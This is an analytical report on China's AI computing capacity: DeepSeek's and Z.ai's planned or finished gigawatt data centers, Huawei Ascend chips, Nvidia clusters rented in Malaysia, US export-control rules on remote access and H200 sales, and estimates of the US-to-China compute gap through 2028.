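The gigawatt figure, the chip order and the dates all come from people Bloomberg did not name. DeepSeek declined to comment on the July report, according to 虎嗅's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026). The plan combines DeepSeek's own buildings with space leased from other companies, so the gigawatt may never be at a single site. Part of the capacity should be running between the end of 2027 and early 2028.

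In July nobody outside the project knew which chips it would use, as ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026) noted. The 160,000 chips in the September report would fill only part of a gigawatt-scale facility, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That report named only the region, not the city, but it almost certainly describes the same project.

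DeepSeek itself has said much less publicly. In April 2026 it advertised for data center delivery managers and maintenance engineers in Ulanqab, the first time its job postings had listed a workplace outside Hangzhou and Beijing. The city's big data bureau names DeepSeek among the companies with model-training projects there. Huxiu (虎嗅) concludes that DeepSeek was probably already using other companies' buildings in Ulanqab and now wants its own.

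The company has been more open about Huawei's chips. Fortune (2026) reported that in April DeepSeek said it expected to cut the price of its V4-Pro model as Huawei scaled up production of the Ascend 950. On December 1 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models, and said that Ascend chips already handled large-scale traffic for its V4.1-Flash model. The operating data it released came from 950DT machines, according to Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026). DeepSeek has therefore confirmed that it runs models on the 950DT, but it has not said how many it has or where they are. Huawei expected volume supply to start only around the end of the year, so DeepSeek probably has a small part of the 160,000 so far.

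### What a gigawatt of 950DTs would amount to

Epoch AI's projection for Building 6 at Horinger implies about 270 H100e per megawatt of IT power. The table applies that ratio to the reported order and to a full gigawatt, measured both ways.

| Case | Ascend 950DT chips | IT power (MW) | Capacity (H100e) | Share of Colossus 2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported order | 160,000 | about 300 | 81,000 | 5.5% |
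| Full gigawatt of facility power | about 380,000 | 714 | about 190,000 | 13% |
| Full gigawatt of IT power | about 540,000 | 1,000 | about 270,000 | 18% |

The middle row is probably the better reading, because the reports describe the gigawatt as the power the facility would consume. Even the cluster in the last row would be no larger than the first stage of Colossus 2, which reached 278,000 H100e in October 2025 on about a quarter of the power.

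DeepSeek could end up with more than this if it fills the later buildings with the faster Ascend 960. The gain per megawatt depends on how much more power the 960 draws.

Electricity is unlikely to delay the project. Ulanqab is on the western Inner Mongolia grid, which the regional government owns and which is separate from State Grid, the company that supplies most of China. 虎嗅 argues that this explains why the city is winning gigawatt projects now, because it has long had cool weather and cheap power. A wind or solar farm that supplies a data center over a private line takes revenue from the grid company. In western Inner Mongolia, the same government owns the grid company and wants to attract data centers, so it can settle that conflict itself. Direct supply costs about 0.28 yuan per kilowatt-hour, 0.07 less than power from the grid. For a gigawatt site at 80 percent load, this saves nearly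 500 million yuan (about $73 million) a year, a tiny amount compared with the cost of the chips.

### How long Huawei would need to deliver

DeepSeek's order is half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and other customers want the same chips. China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design* cites a Reuters report that ByteDance has reserved half of Huawei's Ascend 950 output and that Alibaba and Tencent have each ordered hundreds of thousands of chips. These orders probably include the more plentiful 950PR. Huawei is also trying to export a few chips, and DeepSeek's full order could take more than a year to deliver, according to 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026).

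A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's wafer figures imply that in 2027 Huawei will make about half a million H100e of chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If all of them were 950DTs, that would be about a million chips, or some 83,000 a month. DeepSeek would have its 160,000 in about 13 months if it got 15 percent of them, but would need more than three years if it got 5 percent.

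Deliveries that start in earnest in early 2027 would therefore finish around the time DeepSeek wants its first buildings running. The order fits that schedule only if Huawei gives DeepSeek priority, which it may well do. 电脑商情在线's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) reports that the two companies will jointly define a SuperPoD suited to long texts. Huawei hasn't named the customer for its 256,000-chip cluster. Nothing public connects that cluster to DeepSeek, but if it turned out to be DeepSeek's, Huawei would have one very large order to fill instead of two.

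DeepSeek can probably afford 160,000 cards, which would cost $5.9 billion at Huawei's September price of about $37,000 each. It completed a $15 billion private funding round in October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). Filling the full site's gigawatt of IT power would cost about $20 billion for the cards alone, more than that round raised.

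### Z.ai's finished and mostly empty gigawatt

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is further along with construction. Bloomberg reported on July 20, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the company had completed a one-gigawatt data center for Chinese chips only and had switched on part of it. Z.ai has little choice of supplier because the US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025, cutting off its legal access to Nvidia's chips (Tom's Hardware, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, 2026).

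| | DeepSeek | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Designed power | about 1 GW | 1 GW |
| Location | Ulanqab | not disclosed |
| Status | Planned, first part due late 2027 or early 2028 | Building finished, partly running in July 2026 |
| Chips | At least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs planned | At least 10,000 reportedly installed by July |
| Capacity of those chips | about 81,000 H100e | about 8,000 H100e if they are Ascend 910Cs |
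| Reported use | Serving users | Training and serving |
| Company's response | Declined to comment | No immediate response |

The figure of 10,000 installed chips comes from 中财网's *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (2026), a short item on a financial news site. It may be a garbled version of Bloomberg's claim that Z.ai has built or operates several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, not necessarily all at the new site. If the figure is right, the chips would draw about 14 megawatts of IT power at the ratio Epoch AI uses for VNET's campus, or less than 2 percent of the new site's design capacity.

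Filling the whole gigawatt would take about 730,000 Ascend 910Cs, while Huawei shipped 812,000 AI chips of all kinds in 2025. Z.ai's site is thus a good example of a Chinese building that is ready long before its chips. No public report suggests that it holds more computing capacity than Horinger, and Epoch AI's search of the main Chinese hubs, published four months later, did not find a site with more capacity either.

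For training, cluster size matters more than building size. A cluster of more than 10,000 chips is modest by American standards, since each building at Stargate Abilene holds 50,000 much faster chips.

### Why the same chips are worth less for training

Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from trillions of words, and the chips must keep exchanging updates so that they all work on the same version. Post-training then improves the model's behavior, largely by having it write many answers, scoring them and adjusting the model accordingly. Much of post-training resembles serving a model to users, because the chips mostly run copies of a finished model, which don't need to wait for one another.

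Tech Buzz China compared the 950DT with Nvidia's GB300 on each kind of work. The last column applies its ratios to DeepSeek's order.

| Measure | 950DTs needed to match one GB300 | 160,000 950DTs equal |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 | about 80,000 GB300s |
| Serving users, in practice | 2.9 to 3.3 | 48,000 to 55,000 GB300s |
| Peak arithmetic speed | about 5 | about 32,000 GB300s |
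| Training large models, in practice | 8 to 10 | 16,000 to 20,000 GB300s |

The cluster has about three times as much effective capacity for serving as for training. Its peak speed, on which H100e is based, falls in between, so H100e overstates the training capacity of Huawei's chips by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Tech Buzz China's ratios are rough because they come from its own model, not from side-by-side tests of the two chips, but their order is plausible. The 950DT's fast memory helps it most in serving, where it also uses about the same energy per word as the GB300.

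Serving is financially attractive for DeepSeek, which says each 950DT card earns 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a 250,000-yuan card would earn back its price in about three months of continuous use, before the cost of servers, power and idle time. Chinese developers are also short of serving capacity. In July, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers days after launching its Kimi K3 model, to save its chips for existing subscribers.

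### What Chinese labs have trained on Chinese chips

The public record includes one failure and several successes, though most of the successes rest on the developers' word.

| Model | Developer | Chinese hardware | Work done on it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | DeepSeek | Ascend | Training run, not completed | Secondhand account |
| TeleChat3-MoE | China Telecom and Huawei | Thousands of Ascend chips | All training | Technical report |
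| LongCat 2.0 | Meituan | More than 50,000 accelerators, maker not named | Training | Company disclosure |
| V4 | DeepSeek | Ascend | Some training, stage not specified | Press report |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Ascend | All training | Press report |
| V4 family | SLAI T-Rex project | An Ascend SuperPoD | Post-training | Technical report |

DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Ascend chips is the best-known case. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still couldn't complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI describes this in a single passage, without giving the number of chips or the cause of the failure. The attempt also predates the 950DT, so it is better evidence about the older chips and their software than about the planned cluster.

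DeepSeek's use of Chinese chips to train its next large model, V4, is less clear. The company released a preview on April 24, 2026, and Huawei announced that its whole SuperPoD line was "fully adapted" to running it, according to the South China Morning Post. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the training, but Huawei never specified which stage.

The best clue about DeepSeek's computing power is a transcript that leaked online after its founder, Liang Wenfeng, privately answered investors' questions for about four hours in July. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to roughly 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Bloomberg reported that the leak frustrated Liang and that DeepSeek paused its fundraising afterward. This suggests that the meeting took place, though it doesn't confirm every line of the transcript.

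Tech Buzz China calculated that 16,000 chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) a day with V4-Pro, the larger version of the model, and 11 to 17 trillion with a fleet mostly running the smaller V4-Flash. It put DeepSeek's demand, excluding its free chatbot, at 3 to 10 trillion a day. The fleet Liang described is therefore about the right size to serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of its post-training, but it is weak evidence that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei's chips. The technical report *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) also covers only post-training, describing how all of V4's parameters were adjusted on an Ascend SuperPoD.

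Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local-services company, offers the strongest evidence of pre-training at scale. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The number of parameters makes the run sound larger than it was. LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 48 billion parameters for each token. The standard estimate of the computation is six operations per active parameter per token, and Meituan trained on more than 35 trillion tokens:

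6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about 2 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

Meituan didn't name the chip but said it had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 series and suggests the older 910B, with 64 gigabytes, or something similar. Tech Buzz China assumed that the chips ran at 30 percent of their peak speed, as Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascends, and that failures and restarts took further time. Under those assumptions, the run would have needed about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on the full cluster, which is consistent with Meituan's report.

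The claim is therefore believable, though Meituan hasn't published the run's duration, its failure rate or how much of the chips' speed it achieved. On outside benchmarks, LongCat scores near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well behind the leading models.

The evidence from two other cases is weaker. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes models of 105 billion to over a trillion parameters, trained entirely on Ascend chips. It reports that speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips, but only on clusters of thousands. Huawei employees also co-wrote it, so it shows what is possible with the manufacturer's help. Tom's Hardware says only that Z.ai "purportedly" trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Ascend chips. If confirmed, the claim would matter because the model led the rankings of openly available models within a week of its release in June.

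### Huawei's software

The many layers of software a training run needs help explain the R2 failure. Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a framework built around Nvidia's GPUs. On an Ascend chip, an adapter translates each PyTorch operation into a routine from CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, and another library moves data between chips. If a routine is missing, slow or slightly inaccurate, the developer has to find it and work around it.

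Small errors can build up over weeks of training. The TeleChat3 team had to develop methods to check the numerical results of individual operations and of the whole system. Meituan made its operations repeatable and added checks for random memory errors. It says it finished training without having to roll back to an earlier version of the model. A well-staffed lab can evidently do this work, but other developers have already done much of it for Nvidia's hardware.

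Serving models on Ascend chips also has software problems. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study from July, examined the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running models. Its developers maintain it separately from the main program and have rewritten large parts of it, so some features work only in certain versions. DeepSeek's DeepInfer, released five months later, gives other companies an alternative tuned for the 950 series. DeepSeek says it matches the best in the world on speed and cost, but the published version supports only one DeepSeek model and doesn't help with training.

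Z.ai bought expertise by acquiring XCore Sigma, a spin-off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that writes software for running models on chips from different makers, as Chang reported in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (2026). This could let Z.ai use whatever Chinese chips it can get for serving models and running experiments. A single large training run would still need a uniform cluster, because chips from different makers use different networks and number formats.

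### Could DeepSeek's cluster train a frontier model?

At peak 8-bit speed, 160,000 Ascend 950DTs could repeat Grok 4's training computation in 36 days. Tech Buzz China made a more realistic estimate for a run the size of Kimi K3, at 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations: 50,000 950DTs would need about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, and 50,000 GB300s would need about five days.

At the same efficiency, DeepSeek's cluster would finish the K3-sized run in 15 days. Training Grok 4 took about 21 times as much computation, so repeating that run would take more than ten months, with a range from seven months to over two and a half years. A site with a gigawatt of facility power could repeat it in about four and a half months. These times are probably too short, because larger clusters usually lose more time to failures and communication.

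By this measure, DeepSeek's site could handle the largest known training run of 2025 once it is full, some time after the start of 2028. The American frontier should be far ahead by then. Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would use around 2.5 million H100e by late 2027, about 13 times the capacity of a full gigawatt site, without accounting for Huawei's lower efficiency.

A good model may need far less computation than that. Some Western commentators describe Kimi K3 as frontier-class, and its pre-training took an estimated one-twentieth of Grok 4's computation, because it activates only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. If that estimate is right, 160,000 950DTs are more than enough to pre-train a strong model. But the estimate assumes that K3's training data was the same size as LongCat's, since Moonshot hasn't disclosed the size of its own. K3 also doesn't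 prove what Chinese chips can do. Tech Buzz China believes that Moonshot and DeepSeek still reserve their Nvidia hardware for their most important runs.

The final training run also accounts for perhaps a fifth or less of the computation that goes into a model, because researchers first test designs and train smaller versions. Tech Buzz China estimates that a K3-sized program mostly on Chinese hardware would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year. DeepSeek's order is large enough, but the company would have to divert a third to two thirds of the chips it is buying for serving customers.

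## Nvidia clusters in Malaysia and other ways Chinese labs get US chips

The largest cluster that Chinese developers are likely to be using is in Malaysia. DayOne, a Singapore-based data center company, runs the Nusajaya campus in the Malaysian state of Johor. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, updated in October 2026, estimates that the campus has 584,000 H100e on 473 megawatts of IT power. That is nearly five times the computing capacity of VNET's Ulanqab campus and about 40 percent of Colossus 2's.

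The campus uses Nvidia chips that US export rules don't let Chinese companies buy. Those companies could legally rent them abroad until November 2026, when the US government restricted such rentals. Other US chips reach China as licensed imports or through smugglers. In January 2026 the government made it easier to sell one older Nvidia chip to China.

### What is running at Nusajaya

Crews began clearing the land in June 2023. The table gives the stages in Epoch AI's timeline.

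| Date | Buildings running | Capacity (H100e) | IT power (MW) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1 and 2 | 34,000 | 50 | DayOne's website |
| January 2026 | 1 to 6 | 282,000 | 240 | Finished exteriors, DayOne's total for Johor |
| October 2026 | 1 to 10 | 584,000 | 473 | Extrapolation from April |

The last stage, Buildings 7 to 10, is the least certain. The buildings looked mostly complete in early April, and Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and three more to bring them to full capacity. If they are not yet running, Nusajaya has 282,000 H100e, still more than twice as much as VNET's campus. Epoch AI left out three older buildings at Nusajaya because the later ones were reportedly the first in the region able to support large-scale AI computing.

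Epoch AI estimates that the campus has a mix of Nvidia H100s and B300s. Its figures imply H100s in the first two buildings and about 220,000 B300s in the other eight. If all ten buildings had H100s, the same power would support only about 320,000 H100e.

DayOne is still expanding. In September 2026 it had about 962 megawatts in service across ten markets and another 1,328 under construction, according to 智东西's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026). A month later DayOne (2026) announced that customers had booked 2.3 gigawatts. In October seven banks lent it another 15 billion ringgit ($3.67 billion) for Johor, doubling its financing there, according to Hsiao's *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (2026).

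### Who owns and uses the chips

DayOne supplies buildings, power and cooling. Its customers, or companies that serve them, provide the chips. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips at Nusajaya as unknown.

The best clue about the user is in DayOne's filing for a US stock listing. One unnamed customer provided nearly 70 percent of DayOne's revenue in both 2025 and the first half of 2026. 智东西 reported that The Information had identified this customer as ByteDance. DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $512 million, so the customer paid about $350 million. Nusajaya accounts for about half of DayOne's capacity in service, so a customer of that size almost certainly uses part of it.

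DayOne also has Chinese roots. It began in 2022 as the international business of GDS, a large Chinese data center company, and separated from it in 2025. Its two largest shareholders are the investment firms Coatue and Hillhouse, according to *DayOne Closes $4.5B Series C as GDS’ Overseas Unit Eyes $20B IPO* (Cole, 2026).

Oracle may own the chips at Nusajaya. SemiAnalysis has reported that ByteDance is Oracle's largest customer and that their largest joint cluster is in Southeast Asia. Erich Grunewald forecast in *Where will China get its compute in 2026?* that this cluster would reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. That is about 625,000 H100e, 7 percent more than Epoch AI's estimate for Nusajaya. ChinaTalk places a ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor. Nusajaya has about the right size, location and opening date to be the cluster Grunewald described, but this is an inference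 from three separate sources.

According to ChinaTalk, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was also working with Nvidia through a company called Aolani Cloud. ChinaTalk also counts projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region to Chinese companies.

The time data takes to travel between China and overseas chips probably doesn't stop Chinese companies from using those chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts such runs are possible because of this delay, but a reader replied that it should not matter. During training, the chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the site, while engineers in China only need to send instructions and receive results. The reader thought Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. At peak speed, Nusajaya could repeat Grok 4's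 training computation in five days, but it isn't known whether its ten buildings share a network fast enough for a single run, or how many of its chips serve ByteDance's apps instead.

### Why renting was legal when buying was not

US export controls apply to goods, software and technology that leave the country or are transferred abroad. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, concluded in an advisory opinion that they did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that rented an Nvidia chip in Malaysia received the results of the chip's calculations but never owned the chip.

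Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips are delivered elsewhere. Some exporters apparently doubted that this requirement still applied after the US government stopped enforcing the broader AI Diffusion Rule in 2025. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that it still applied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised its clients that the requirement covers Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

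The May guidance did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using or servicing chips they already had (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026). Under the guidance, ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license to buy a B300, but an American cloud company could buy one and rent it to ByteDance without a license. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who introduced a bill on cloud computing in June, described this as China "simply renting what they can't buy" (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026).

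### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access in mid-November that took effect on November 19. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by using data centers in third countries.

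Under the rule, a company needs a license to ship advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing capacity to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number:

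- One H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP
- Threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100e

About 300 B300s, or just over four NVL72 racks, would reach the threshold. Nusajaya has about 770 times that capacity. BIS adds together data centers that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips among several sites. The rule also covers chips that an operator bought for other customers and later assigns to Chinese ones.

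Operators that already provide more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", so the penalty is mainly the loss of future chips. A company like Oracle, which is installing Nvidia chips at many sites, would have a lot to lose. A small operator that doesn't plan to buy more chips might continue without a license.

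BIS also added a license requirement for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees an unusually high risk that chips will be diverted. US-headquartered companies are exempt from that requirement if the exporter reports the shipment. These companies could still fill new data halls in Johor for other customers, but would need a license to serve ByteDance.

Several points are unsettled:

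- Morrison Foerster considers some of what BIS wrote about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable", so past rentals may not have been as clearly lawful as operators thought.
- The rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which could matter to ByteDance because TikTok depends on one.
- The rule controls shipments abroad, so it probably doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips located in the United States.
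- BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027 and could still change the threshold.

The rule's survival also depends on relations with China. BIS issued it on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Chinese leader Xi Jinping, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Congress could make the restriction harder to reverse. The House has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, and many Republicans now support tighter controls on chips, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's press release *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar called the rule an important step.

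### H200 sales to China

The Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales to China of the H200, which counts as one H100e. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried out the decision in January 2026 by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licenses for these sales.

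Among other conditions, the rule published in the Federal Register caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50 percent of the amount shipped to US customers. The seller must also show that the exports won't delay American orders, and the buyer must screen its own users to keep out prohibited ones. Morrison Foerster's list of changes in the November rule doesn't include a withdrawal of this policy.

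*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, makes the strongest published argument against the sales. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing capacity than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's newer estimates support him, implying that all Chinese companies together will produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, about the same in 2027, and perhaps 1.8 million in 2028.

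McGuire also considered a case in which Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally. Each would get 750,000 in 2026 and, if sales rose by half, another 1.1 million in 2027. A company that put all its chips at one site could have almost 1.9 million H100e there by the end of 2027. This is close to the projections for the largest American sites at that date, Cedar Rapids (2.25 million) and Goodnight (2 million). The site would need about 2.8 gigawatts of IT power, though, because the H200 is an older and less efficient chip.

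The 50 percent cap makes sales on that scale unlikely. Nvidia made roughly 3.2 million chips of the H200's generation in 2024 and 2025, according to the production figures McGuire uses. Even if all of them had been H200s sold to American customers, the cap would allow only about 1.6 million to go to China. To raise the limit much, Nvidia would have to sell many more H200s in the United States, where customers now prefer newer chips.

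Supporters of the sales argue that Huawei is becoming a serious competitor, so refusing to sell Nvidia's chips would give Huawei the Chinese market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made a related argument in 2025 for a weaker chip, the H20. According to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), he told Trump that the United States had to continue exports to keep its lead in AI, and that Nvidia stood to lose $5.5 billion.

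This argument has some merit, because Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips help Huawei improve its software. Nvidia also has many Chinese developers to lose, since over 90 percent of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 that Blablová and Rahman examined were trained on Western hardware. But Huawei doesn't have enough memory to meet Chinese demand now, so through 2028 most imported H200s would add to China's computing capacity instead of replacing Ascends. McGuire's case is stronger for that period, while the case for selling depends on what happens to Huawei's market afterward.

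China's government has imposed its own limits on US chips, blocking imports of the H20 and telling data centers with state support to use only Chinese chips. McGuire thinks the H20 block was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. ChinaTalk's 2026 count included no H200s because the orders were unconfirmed and "in regulatory limbo". There is little public evidence of large deliveries since then. Ascend chips are also scarce and rising in price, which would be surprising if H200s were arriving by the hundreds of thousands.

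### Smuggled chips

Smugglers usually buy chips through a company outside China that appears to be a legitimate customer, then ship the servers to China. In one recent case, US authorities uncovered an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. After that news, ChinaTalk raised its estimate of the chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents.

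The other case is Megaspeed, which investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News reported that the Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, a Chinese businesswoman. A headline on The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* page links those ties to more than $7 billion of chip sales to China.

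All that money could have bought roughly 175,000 B300s at about $40,000 each, or 440,000 H100e. That is nearly as much as ChinaTalk's estimate for all smuggling through 2025. But some of the chips may never have reached China, because Megaspeed also rents out chips in Southeast Asia. Adding smuggled and rented chips together could therefore count some of them twice.

Smuggled chips are less useful in a large cluster than the same number of legally bought chips. Nvidia won't service them, and failures are common in a training run on tens of thousands of chips. ChinaTalk notes that it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

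### How much comes through each channel

The table compares ChinaTalk's count of the computing capacity available to Chinese companies with Grunewald's forecast of what they would acquire during 2026. Grunewald gave his figures in B300-equivalents, converted here at 2.5 H100e each.

| Channel | Available in 2026, ChinaTalk (H100e) | Range | Acquired during 2026, Grunewald (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
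| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | not counted |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | about 480,000, all H200s |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | part of about 120,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | about 200,000 from Huawei |
| Total | 2,800,000 | 1,800,000–4,800,000 | about 800,000 (375,000–1,500,000) |

Grunewald's figure of 120,000 also includes Ascend chips that foreign factories made for Huawei through front companies. He left out rented chips because the Chinese companies don't own them.

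Renting is the largest channel in ChinaTalk's count and the least certain. ChinaTalk assigned a range of possible sizes to each known or reported cluster, then applied a multiplier to account for clusters nobody has found. It asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their capacity served Chinese customers, and none would say. In a second article, ChinaTalk estimated how much computing capacity China's models would need and also got about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is reassuring, but ChinaTalk expects both estimates to be right only to within a factor of ten.

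The rented total may now be higher than ChinaTalk's estimate, because ChinaTalk published it before Nusajaya's last four buildings were due to open. Nusajaya alone would account for more than half of that estimate.

Grunewald's forecast looks too high for H200s, given the lack of evidence for large deliveries, and too low for Huawei. Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is 880,000 H100e, more than four times Grunewald's figure. The two errors would partly cancel out in the total.

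The legal imports are also weaker for training than their total capacity suggests, because almost half of that capacity comes from about 1.5 million H20s and most of the rest from chips bought between 2020 and 2023. The smuggled and rented chips are more modern, and the B300s at Nusajaya are among the best chips anyone had in 2025.

### How large a cluster each channel could supply by 2028

The estimates below are for one site and one main user.

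| Channel | Largest documented cluster now (H100e) | Plausible largest by the end of 2028 (H100e) | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting abroad | 584,000 (Nusajaya) | about 600,000 without new licenses, 1.2 million with them | US licenses |
| Legal imports | 32,000 (Alibaba's Zhangbei campus) | 120,000 to 400,000 | Both governments |
| Smuggling | none documented | up to about 150,000 | Enforcement and repairs |

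Renting could give Chinese labs the largest cluster. With Rubin chips, a new campus with as much power as Nusajaya would have about 1.2 million H100e, and DayOne is building nearly three times that much power across its markets. But since November, cloud companies have needed a license to equip such a campus for a Chinese customer. If BIS refuses to grant licenses, Chinese companies will probably keep at most the capacity they rent now, and they could lose some of it. An owner that wants more Nvidia chips has good reason to give its capacity to other customers after February 2027. It should have little trouble finding those customers because demand for AI chips is strong.

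The lower H200 figure assumes that four companies equally split the 480,000 chips in Grunewald's forecast, and the upper figure assumes that they split the 1.6 million the cap might allow. Even the upper figure is less than Nusajaya has today. One company could build a larger cluster by buying most of the chips, but only if Washington kept approving licenses and Beijing let one buyer have that many. Either government could stop the sales within weeks, but chips already delivered would stay in China, so an H200 cluster, once built, is safer than a rented one.

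Smuggling is harder to shut off completely because it doesn't depend on anyone's permission, but the chips arrive in scattered lots. The $2.6 billion in the Supermicro case would have bought about 65,000 B300s, or 160,000 H100e. A buyer would need nearly all the chips from a smuggling network that size to build a cluster slightly larger than VNET's, and would then have to keep it running without Nvidia's help.

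## The ratio of US to Chinese training compute in 2026, 2027 and 2028

In late November 2026, the largest AI site in the United States had about 12 times the computing capacity of the largest one in China. Epoch AI put SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100 equivalents, while VNET's campus at Ulanqab had about 123,000. If the Nusajaya campus in Malaysia counted as Chinese, the ratio would be about 2.5 to 1. The ratio also depends on whether one compares sites, training runs, developers, budgets or whole countries.

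### The largest site on each side

The table uses Epoch AI's latest estimate or projection for each site. The last column compares the IT power of the two sites in the row.

| Date | Largest US site (H100e) | Largest site in China (H100e) | Compute ratio | Plausible range | IT power ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Colossus 2, 1,475,000 | VNET Ulanqab, 123,000 | 12 to 1 | 7 to 19 | 5.6 to 1 |
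| Late 2027 | Cedar Rapids, 2,251,000 | VNET Ulanqab, 388,000 | 5.8 to 1 | 5 to 18 | 1.6 to 1 |
| End of 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin, 4,528,000 | VNET Ulanqab, 388,000 | 12 to 1 | 4 to 25 | 3.2 to 1 |

The 2026 range reflects errors in the estimates. Epoch AI expects its figure for a record-holding site to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true capacity four times out of five, and its figure for any other site to be within a factor of 1.5. If the two errors are independent, the error in the ratio is:

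√((ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.5)²) ≈ 0.48, and e^0.48 ≈ 1.6

Dividing and multiplying the ratio of 12 to 1 by 1.6 gives a range of 7 to 19. The range includes the ratio of 17 to 1 that would result if VNET's racks were only 71 percent full, but it doesn't account for a large Chinese site that Epoch AI has missed. The ratio also changes when Epoch AI updates a page. Earlier in November, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1.112 million H100e, which would give 9 to 1.

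No other known site in China would change the 2026 figure. Epoch AI expects Huawei's Horinger campus to reach 104,000 H100e in late December. According to Epoch AI's change log, Envision's building in Ulanqab has been running since November 1, with only 48,000 H100e.

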